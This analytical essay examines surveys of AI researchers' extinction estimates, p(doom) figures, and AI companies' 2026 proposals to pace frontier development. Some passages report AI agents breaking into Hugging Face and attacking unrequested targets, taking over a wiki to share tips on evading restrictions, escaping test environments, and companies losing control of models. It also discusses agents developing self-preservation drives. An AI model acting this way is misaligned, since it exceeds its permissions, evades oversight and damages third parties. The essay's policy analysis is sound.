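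## Expert surveys and stated probabilities of catastrophe

Unlike a list of signatures, a survey can indicate what share of AI researchers fear a catastrophe, because worried and unworried people answer the same questions. But the figure the public sees still depends on who is invited, who replies, how the question is worded, which statistic the researchers choose and how journalists report it.

The best-known number is 5%, which many headlines gave as the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. It comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* presented the results as a preprint in January 2024, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in October 2025.

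### Who gets asked and who answers

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people to take its survey, everyone it could contact who had recently published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 15% took part. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.

Because 85% of the people invited did not respond, the results may differ considerably from the views of the whole group. On one question, 47% of respondents put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7%, if no nonrespondent would have given such a high figure, to 92%, if all of them would have. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the results, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had been less likely to open the survey.

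AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a good answer to part of the concern about who responded. Respondents who said they had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median answer of 5%, so people with a passion for the subject can't be the reason for that figure. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit out of annoyance at the later questions. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but people who had studied in Asia also took part less and gave higher risks. These findings don't rule out a bias that nobody measured.

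*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to an audience at Harvard University. The mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was in the 40% to 60% band. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about existential risk, which probably explains much of the difference, but the wording had also changed slightly and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys.

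### Four questions about the same catastrophe

AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. It also asked nearly all of them a more general question, in which they assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

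| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

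The first two rows are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. A part can't be more probable than the whole:

$$P(\text{extinction through loss of control}) \le P(\text{extinction through AI})$$

Yet respondents gave the narrower event a higher median and mean probability. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2 ($\sqrt{23^2/1321 + 26^2/661}$, where 23 and 26 are the standard deviations), so chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 survey had the same two medians.

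Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. One explanation is that, unlike the first, the second question supplies a cause, in Entman's terms, which makes the event easier to imagine. The second question's grammar is also ambiguous. Some respondents may have read it as being about how likely extinction would be *if* people couldn't control AI, in which case a higher answer would be reasonable.

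Wording changed the forecasts of dates far more. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047 but every job only by 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. When asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, respondents gave one 17 years away, but when asked for the chance in particular years, their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Grace and colleagues report these effects, and they ask several versions of a question to find them.

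A 2022 study by Karger and colleagues found an even bigger effect. One group saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, before giving their own answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of other respondents. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this only once, and that somebody who means one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. The reply is fair, but while it suggests that people who typed 5% didn't mean one in a million, it doesn't show that they could tell 5% from 2%.

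### From ten answers to a headline

Suppose ten experts give these probabilities of an AI catastrophe: 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The numbers are invented, but they are spread out much like real estimates.

| Statistic | Calculation | Result | Headline it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 163 ÷ 10 | 16.3% | "Experts put risk of AI catastrophe at 16%" |
| Median | Halfway between the fifth and sixth answers | 5% | "Typical expert sees 5% risk of AI catastrophe" |
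| Share at or above 10% | 4 of 10 | 40% | "Four in ten experts see at least a one-in-ten risk" |

All three headlines are accurate. Six of the ten experts answered 5% or more, and six answered 5% or less, so an editor could write either that most experts see a real danger or that most think the risk is small.

A change of mind also affects each statistic differently. If the most worried expert went from 80% to 20%, the mean would fall to 10.3% and the other two figures would stay the same. If an expert who said 5% went up to 10%, the mean would barely change, but the median would rise to 7.5% and the share to half. The median better describes a typical expert, but someone who had to place a bet with no idea which of the ten was right would do well to use the mean.

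In January 2024, reporters mostly cited the median, but some described it badly. IT Brew (2024) called 5% the "average estimate", which many readers would take to be the mean, 16.2%. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opened by giving a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", although the question about control had a median of 10%. Both articles mentioned extinction but left out disempowerment. AI Impacts says it isn't clear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind, and that some wrote in other disasters.

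Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) reported that a majority of researchers put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. It kept the condition that very capable machines would have to exist first, which most short accounts would drop. The same survey could have supported a more optimistic story, since 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

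### Funders, question wording and the survey team's reply

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* thought the survey was biased from the start. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to human existence. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions, because many were written from what he called the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

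Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers that she has published one of the best pieces on the arguments *against* expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. AI Impacts says it has little reason to please anyone because funding for such work has been easy to find. It also spends much of the money on paying respondents, to reduce bias.

The results partly test Dietterich's objection to questions that told people to assume very capable machines would exist. The general question included that assumption and had the lowest mean of the four, while the questions that asked only about extinction had means of 14% to 19%. So the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the answers, but asking about one terrible outcome in isolation may have. The general question had people divide 100% among five outcomes, some of them good, which left less for the worst one.

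Van Erven's objection is harder to assess. Respondents gave higher estimates on the one question that named a mechanism, so more of the detail he wanted might have made the results more alarming.

I don't find the charge that funders bought the answers convincing, and the critics offer no evidence for it. Funders can influence debate more simply by paying for surveys on some subjects and not others. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other sponsors ask different questions. For example, CFR, the American foreign-policy think tank, asked 350 experts who would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035. About 46% expected that only a few actors would, while 54% expected that dozens of states and other groups would. Newspaper readers could learn from that question about concentrated power, which a probability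 of extinction doesn't address.

### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which the team thinks is the largest of its kind so far. The University College London team wanted to know whether public discussion reflected researchers' opinions. In an earlier account of the results, they said researchers' views were "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025).

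Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, on the website of the research programme Responsible AI UK, reports that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" concerned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common concern (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

Existential risk ranked sixteenth, but its rank depends on how the team defined the categories. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives up to 12%, more than malicious use. But it would be just as fair to merge malicious use with misuse, which gives about 20%.

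The 3.4% is consistent with AI Impacts' results because the surveys asked different questions. Suppose that 100 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is certain to spread misinformation. If one survey asks for their greatest worry, all 100 may say misinformation, even though a survey asking for the probability of extinction would find a median of 5%.

About half of the respondents to AI Impacts' survey rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Of these, 86% thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong ranked only seventh for extreme concern.

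Karanam goes too far in answering the title's question with the subtitle "Our survey suggests not", because people can still worry about a risk they rank second or third. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so it may seem odd that anyone who believes in that chance would worry more about fake videos. Perhaps few people weigh harms by multiplying their probability by their size. Or perhaps, as Dietterich suspects, most respondents never analyzed the risk carefully and typed 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

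The British survey also had a lower response rate than AI Impacts' own. AI Impacts puts it at 4% and says the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed forms. AI Impacts is comparing a rival's work with its own, but a low response rate is a weakness in both surveys.

### Tools and agents: Field's two clusters

Individual experts differ much more than these medians imply. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun puts it at effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind such differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements.

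Field reports in the abstract that 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the detailed results give 77%). This statement is fairly easy to agree with. In the same survey, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Similarly, 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and at least 19% must have held that view while agreeing that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

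People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that humans can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that the risks are overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view, and LeCun is a good example of someone who holds it. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control without anyone intending it, and researchers should worry about catastrophe.

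The two clusters group beliefs rather than experts. Field linked two statements if the correlation between them was at least 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other ($0.25^2 \approx 0.06$), so many people can hold beliefs from both clusters. Average agreement with most statements was close to the middle of the scale.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about the concepts used in AI safety. Among academics, 30% had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 70% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. (The abstract says that only 21% of all respondents had heard of it. This can't be right if the detailed results are, since 37% there knew at least a little about it.)

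People read about what already worries them, so sceptics would not necessarily worry more if they read more. Safety researchers learn the vocabulary for their job, and most of it comes from writers who think the danger is real. Field still suggests starting with better explanations of the concepts. AI Impacts found a much weaker link between familiarity and concern. People who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates of the risk than people who hadn't.

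The sample is too small to settle the matter. Field found most of the safety researchers through a Cambridge fellowship that Field also took part in, and about 20 other invitations went to LinkedIn contacts. Every average reported for safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests there were about seven of them. But they are too few to have produced the 77%. Even if there had been ten and all had agreed, leaving them out would lower the figure only to about 75%.

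### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in March 2026, judging by Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a prediction market that was unresolved pending their release. The widely cited 5% figure is therefore more than three years old.

Surveys suggest that support for slowing AI development has grown. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents thought slower progress would be best for humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so comparing them gives only a rough guide to how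 far opinion has shifted.

### What a p(doom) measures

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These numbers are hard to compare because speakers rarely have the same event in mind. The estimates circulating in September 2026 included one of more than 10% from a researcher at Anthropic (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*) and two in Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* One of those two was about 50% with no date attached, and the other was 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. The person who gave the 70% estimate may think the overall risk is much lower if they expect governments to act.

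People who agree on the probability of a catastrophe may still disagree about what to do, because they differ in how much risk they would accept. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, which surveyed people who work in national security, therefore asked about both the risk and the threshold. About 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was already at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership. These answers are more useful to a policymaker than a probability estimate alone. IST gathered them before the summer's incidents in which companies lost control of their models.

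### Does a good forecasting record make a p(doom) credible?

If experts can't justify their probabilities by analysis, their past forecasts might at least show whose judgement to trust. AI Impacts' respondents have done poorly on one question. In 2023 they judged that solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, was among the few tasks that would probably take AI more than ten years. About three years later, AI proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

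Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

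Many forecasters still expect the larger changes to be decades away. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. On the assumption that this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents had also said 2047 for machines that could do *every* task, which sounds harder.

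These records matter for p(doom), but only for part of it. For a catastrophe through loss of control, the probability is roughly a product of three others:

$$p(\text{doom}) = P(\text{AI gets powerful enough}) \times P(\text{people lose control of it}) \times P(\text{the result is catastrophic})$$

where the second and third assume that the earlier steps have happened. Somebody who thinks these are 40%, 25% and 50% has a p(doom) of 5%. If Todd's scores persuade them that they have underestimated progress, they might raise the first number to 80%, and their p(doom) would double to 10%. Even complete certainty about the first step would take it only to 12.5%. A forecaster who was right about FrontierMath has shown some skill on the first factor and very little on the other two. Forecasts of how often AI agents will escape their test environments would be a better check on the second.

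Todd's results therefore give some reason to discount low estimates that rest on slow progress. In Karger and colleagues' 2022 study, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. The superforecasters' estimate should now rise if it was low because they thought powerful AI was far off, but it needn't change much if they thought people would keep control of powerful AI. Eighteen months is also a short period, and the forecasts mostly depended on the speed of progress, so anyone who expected fast progress would have scored well on many questions at once.

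Waiting won't settle the disagreement about extinction either. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity is still here in 2100, both groups will have called that outcome likely, the superforecasters at 99.62% and the other group at 97%. Somebody who had thought the two groups equally credible should then favour the superforecasters by only 50.7% to 49.3% ($0.9962/(0.9962 + 0.97) \approx 0.507$).

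## Company leaders and staff who warn about their own products

Leaders and staff at frontier AI companies have better evidence about their products than surveyed researchers or superforecasters do. They know how the newest models behave before the public does, and they hear about accidents that never make the news. But they also own shares, sell the products and compete for investors, so they have strong reasons to present that evidence selectively.

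A warning is usually more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests. A carmaker that announces its brakes are faulty, for example, will lose sales. Much of the argument about AI executives is over whether their warnings go against their interests, since saying that a product might be too powerful to control also suggests that it is powerful.

Outsiders benefit from inside knowledge only if companies share it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, but according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026), it had kept quiet about an earlier episode that outside researchers discovered. Its agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to swap tips on evading restrictions. Dario Amodei admits to a milder version of the problem at Anthropic, whose risk reports and model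 descriptions run to hundreds of pages: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

### OpenAI's plan for systems that did not exist yet

Eight days before the extinction statement came out in May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by agreeing to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability. They also expected the world to need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to inspect and audit any AI project above a threshold of capability or computing power.

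In 2023, three OpenAI leaders proposed a yearly cap on capability, a form of pacing that much of the industry took up three years later. Their proposal applied only to future systems. They opposed licences and audits for models below a capability threshold and thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. They asked companies to behave extremely responsibly and suggested that they could voluntarily adopt some of the measures a future agency might require. They did not want to stop the development of superintelligence, and thought that stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might not work even then.

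Amodei's requests grew more slowly. For years he asked for laws on transparency, controls on chip exports and data on how AI affects work. In June 2026 he wrote that these measures, which "have felt like all that was possible", were not enough. The hacking ability of his company's model Claude Mythos Preview had changed his view of what governments needed to do. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) summarizes his new position.

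### What 1,171 employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies released *Pacing the Frontier*. It opens by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better, but this is not guaranteed. It says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The resulting speedup is hard to predict, it says, but there is "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems.

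The statement adds that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because competition is intense, and the world lacks the means to deliberately slow all frontier AI development. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as companies automate AI research.

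The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day and later reached 1,171. They include Amodei, his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement. Amodei is technically an employee, but he could also have slowed Anthropic down himself.

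The statement does not call for a slowdown. The US government could grant its request in full by paying for research on how to verify one, and no company would have to delay training a model. The text does not specify who would decide to use the tools, or on what evidence. As with the extinction statement, this vagueness let people who want to slow down now sign alongside people who hope it will never be necessary. The statement also blames competitive pressure in general, which suits companies better than blaming any one of them.

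Some signatories went much further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, which the agreed text does not ask of them. Christian Ryan of Anthropic called an American-backed effort "existential" for the liberties of the free world, but Andreessen might have given the same reason for going faster. Zhao wrote that society might not be ready for the pace of progress and asked for responsible development, but he didn't mention slowing down. Only 76 signatories, about 6%, left comments, so these opinions may be unusually strong.

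The press changed the request in other ways. The headline of Stan's article describes insiders asking for "a way to slow AI down", which is fairly accurate, and Stan explains that the letter is not a call to stop. The headline of Washenko (2026), *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, goes beyond the statement, which does not ask for any rule that would bind companies. The work on tools might lead to regulation, but a signatory could support that work and oppose the regulation.

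### September 2026: Amodei asks companies to slow down

Less than seven weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei did ask for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

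His plan has three steps:

- Every frontier company gives resident outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Nolan reports that the evaluators may publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

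Amodei thinks the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 "made little sense" then because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models give researchers plenty to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good reason not to have stopped research in 2023, but a poor one for waiting until 2026 to develop the means of coordination. Inspectors, legal agreements and measurements take years to develop whether or not the models are worth studying, and the statement Amodei signed in July says they don't exist.

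Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported Amodei within hours, and Jensen Huang disagreed, according to Parekh. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI also agreed to host resident evaluators. Altman said progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety arguments take time and money. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Chris Lehane had promised to work with rival companies even without government support, and to push for mandatory national safety requirements.

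Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. Some of his senior staff had signed the July statement, including Zhao and Meta's director of alignment, Summer Yue. They had asked only for the ability to slow down, so they could still agree with him that it should not be used yet, but people may disagree within companies as well as across them.

Some coverage was imprecise about what the leaders supported. Amodei wanted companies to slow the improvement of capabilities, but Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, described this as slowing the "rollout" of powerful tools. A company could delay every public release and still use its best model internally to build the next one, which is the feedback loop that worried Amodei.

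### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both published more detailed plans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require companies at or near the frontier to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and they couldn't train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

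Amodei announced several voluntary steps at the same time. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to help make later models more capable. Parekh adds that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic can drop them.

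In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that continuing to build smarter AI was imperative but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), which also quotes the two men's warning that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding" might be beyond human control. The two men would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up that control, and thought every frontier company should be willing to say the same.

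| Proposal | What it asks of rivals | What it asks of governments | What it asks of the speaker's own company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Agree on a yearly cap on capability growth | An international inspectorate for the most powerful systems, and no licences or audits below that level | High standards and voluntary first steps |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing | American support for an effort to develop tools | Nothing |
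| Amodei, September 2026 | Resident evaluators, common standards, limits on unchecked progress | Require evaluators, help companies coordinate, negotiate with authoritarian states | Resident evaluators immediately |
| Amodei, November 2026 | The same legal duties as Anthropic | A law with five elements, including a waiting period | A 14-day wait, a delayed training run, staff moved to safety |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Shared limits, with safeguards before each step | Companies would agree on the limits | The same limits, and no superintelligence at the price of human control |

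### Measuring where the limit is

A shared limit needs a measurement that companies trust. A week earlier, Pachocki had proposed perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the average loss over $N$ tokens and the perplexity are

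$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to 1 in 8, its perplexity falls to 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so companies would promise not to go below an agreed level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, a figure companies rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. But he wrote that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and noted that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.

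A perplexity limit leaves a large loophole. Companies measure perplexity after a model has learned to predict text, but before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve scientific problems and write code. A company that had reached the limit could put its spare computing power into reinforcement learning and so make its model better at the work that automates AI research. Perplexity also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. It might be useful in combination with other measurements, as Pachocki himself had suggested.

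### Why companies may race when both want to slow down

The executives' main argument for coordination is that a company that slows down alone will fall behind its competitors. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down ("pace") or race. The numbers below are invented scores for how good each outcome is for each company, with A's score first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
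| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

An executive can sincerely want the AI industry to slow down and still keep their own company racing. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows down, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both slowed down.

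But a leader who believes that racing could kill everybody should not accept those scores, because the winner would die too. Suppose that racing against a rival that paces is worth only 2.5. Then A should pace if it expects B to pace, and race if it expects B to race. If $p$ is the probability that B will pace, A averages $3p + (1-p)$ by pacing and $2.5p + 2(1-p)$ by racing, so pacing is better when $p$ is above two thirds. Each company now needs only to trust the other to pace, and evaluators who can confirm that a rival has slowed down may provide enough of that trust.

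With the original scores, verification works only if someone punishes cheating. Suppose the scores are monthly, the agreement lasts a year, and a company that catches its rival cheating starts racing too. A company that keeps the agreement scores $12 \times 3 = 36$ over the year. One that cheats from the start scores 4 a month until its rival finds out after $d$ months, then 2 a month, for a total of $24 + 2d$. Cheating therefore scores higher only if it stays hidden for more than six months. But a company that cheats near the end faces less punishment. And if a short lead could become permanent, as in an intelligence explosion, even quick detection might come too late.

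It is unclear how much evaluators could confirm. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The redactions in METR's November assessment frustrated the public, but they might matter less for an agreement between companies. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and a rival needs to know whether Anthropic has crossed a limit, not how it trains its models. The bigger difficulty is that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so evaluators might disagree in good faith about whether a company had cheated.

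Companies outside the agreement are another problem. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's. If American companies alone slowed down, they could lose their lead before the extra time ran out. That would conflict with Anthropic's own argument that democracies must lead in AI and not squander their advantage. He proposes tightening export controls while seeking an agreement with China. This might work, but Chinese leaders may be less willing to coordinate with a government that is trying to hold their companies back.

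### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics suspect executives of warning about catastrophe to advertise, to get favourable laws or to draw attention away from present harms, and each motive would lead them to behave differently.

If the warnings were advertising, the people who profit most from excitement about AI should warn the loudest. Huang has profited enormously and dismisses the danger, and Nadella told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By September 2024 he had a large business to promote, and so more reason to warn if warnings were advertising, but the only downside he named in an essay about the coming age of AI was disruption to jobs. Some evidence does support the advertising explanation: Anthropic's shares rose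 about 8% in early trading on the day of its November plan. A single day's price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors didn't expect the plan to hurt the company much.

The charge about favourable laws has more support. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals help Anthropic, because he wants governments to require the tests and audits it already carries out. Karpf also doubts that resident evaluators can stay independent. He argues that bank supervisors are backed by law, whereas evaluators who do the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

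Amodei's November plan answers some of this. It would make the evaluators compulsory and let government or licensed testers block a model. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying a federal law shouldn't protect companies from being sued. A company that wanted a legal shield would ask for the opposite. Karpf's point about competition still stands, since rules that require the same work from every company are easiest for the one that has already done it.

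OpenAI has the worst lobbying record. In June 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, while Altman was publicly calling for global regulation. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models. OpenAI had earlier supported inspections for future systems, but this bill would have applied to it much sooner. It said that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting some of them, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. Lehane's 2026 post supports some state laws, which is a change for OpenAI, but that support will be easier to judge when there is a particular bill.

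Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that warnings about future AI divert attention from present harms. He contrasts AI companies, which talk about enormous future harms, with tobacco companies, which defended themselves by casting doubt on present ones. European officials were discussing discrimination and deepfakes when the warnings of 2023 arrived. That September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

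OpenAI's 2023 proposal fits this explanation well. In it, OpenAI wanted the new agency to concentrate on existential risk, and warned against weakening that focus by applying similar standards to much weaker systems. But the timing doesn't show that anyone meant to distract officials. Kayser-Bril partly accepts this when he writes that executives more likely saw the power of the story and used it. He names Musk as an example, but Musk, who signed the pause letter, did not run OpenAI or Anthropic, and the chief executives of those companies didn't sign it. The AI Act also became law in 2024 with duties for general-purpose models that the Commission's original draft had lacked, so the attention to powerful models brought their makers more regulation as well as less. The charge fits the 2026 proposals poorly, since they would restrict models that the companies are already building and using.

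Sacrifices are better evidence of the speakers' sincerity than their statements. Giving up six weeks is a real sacrifice if Anthropic's American rivals are only a few months behind or ahead. The 14-day wait is a much smaller one. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and wants the driver to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous capability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the period Amodei wants required by law, would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two Amodei says researchers need. Both totals are generous, because staff could keep using the previous model for research while they waited.

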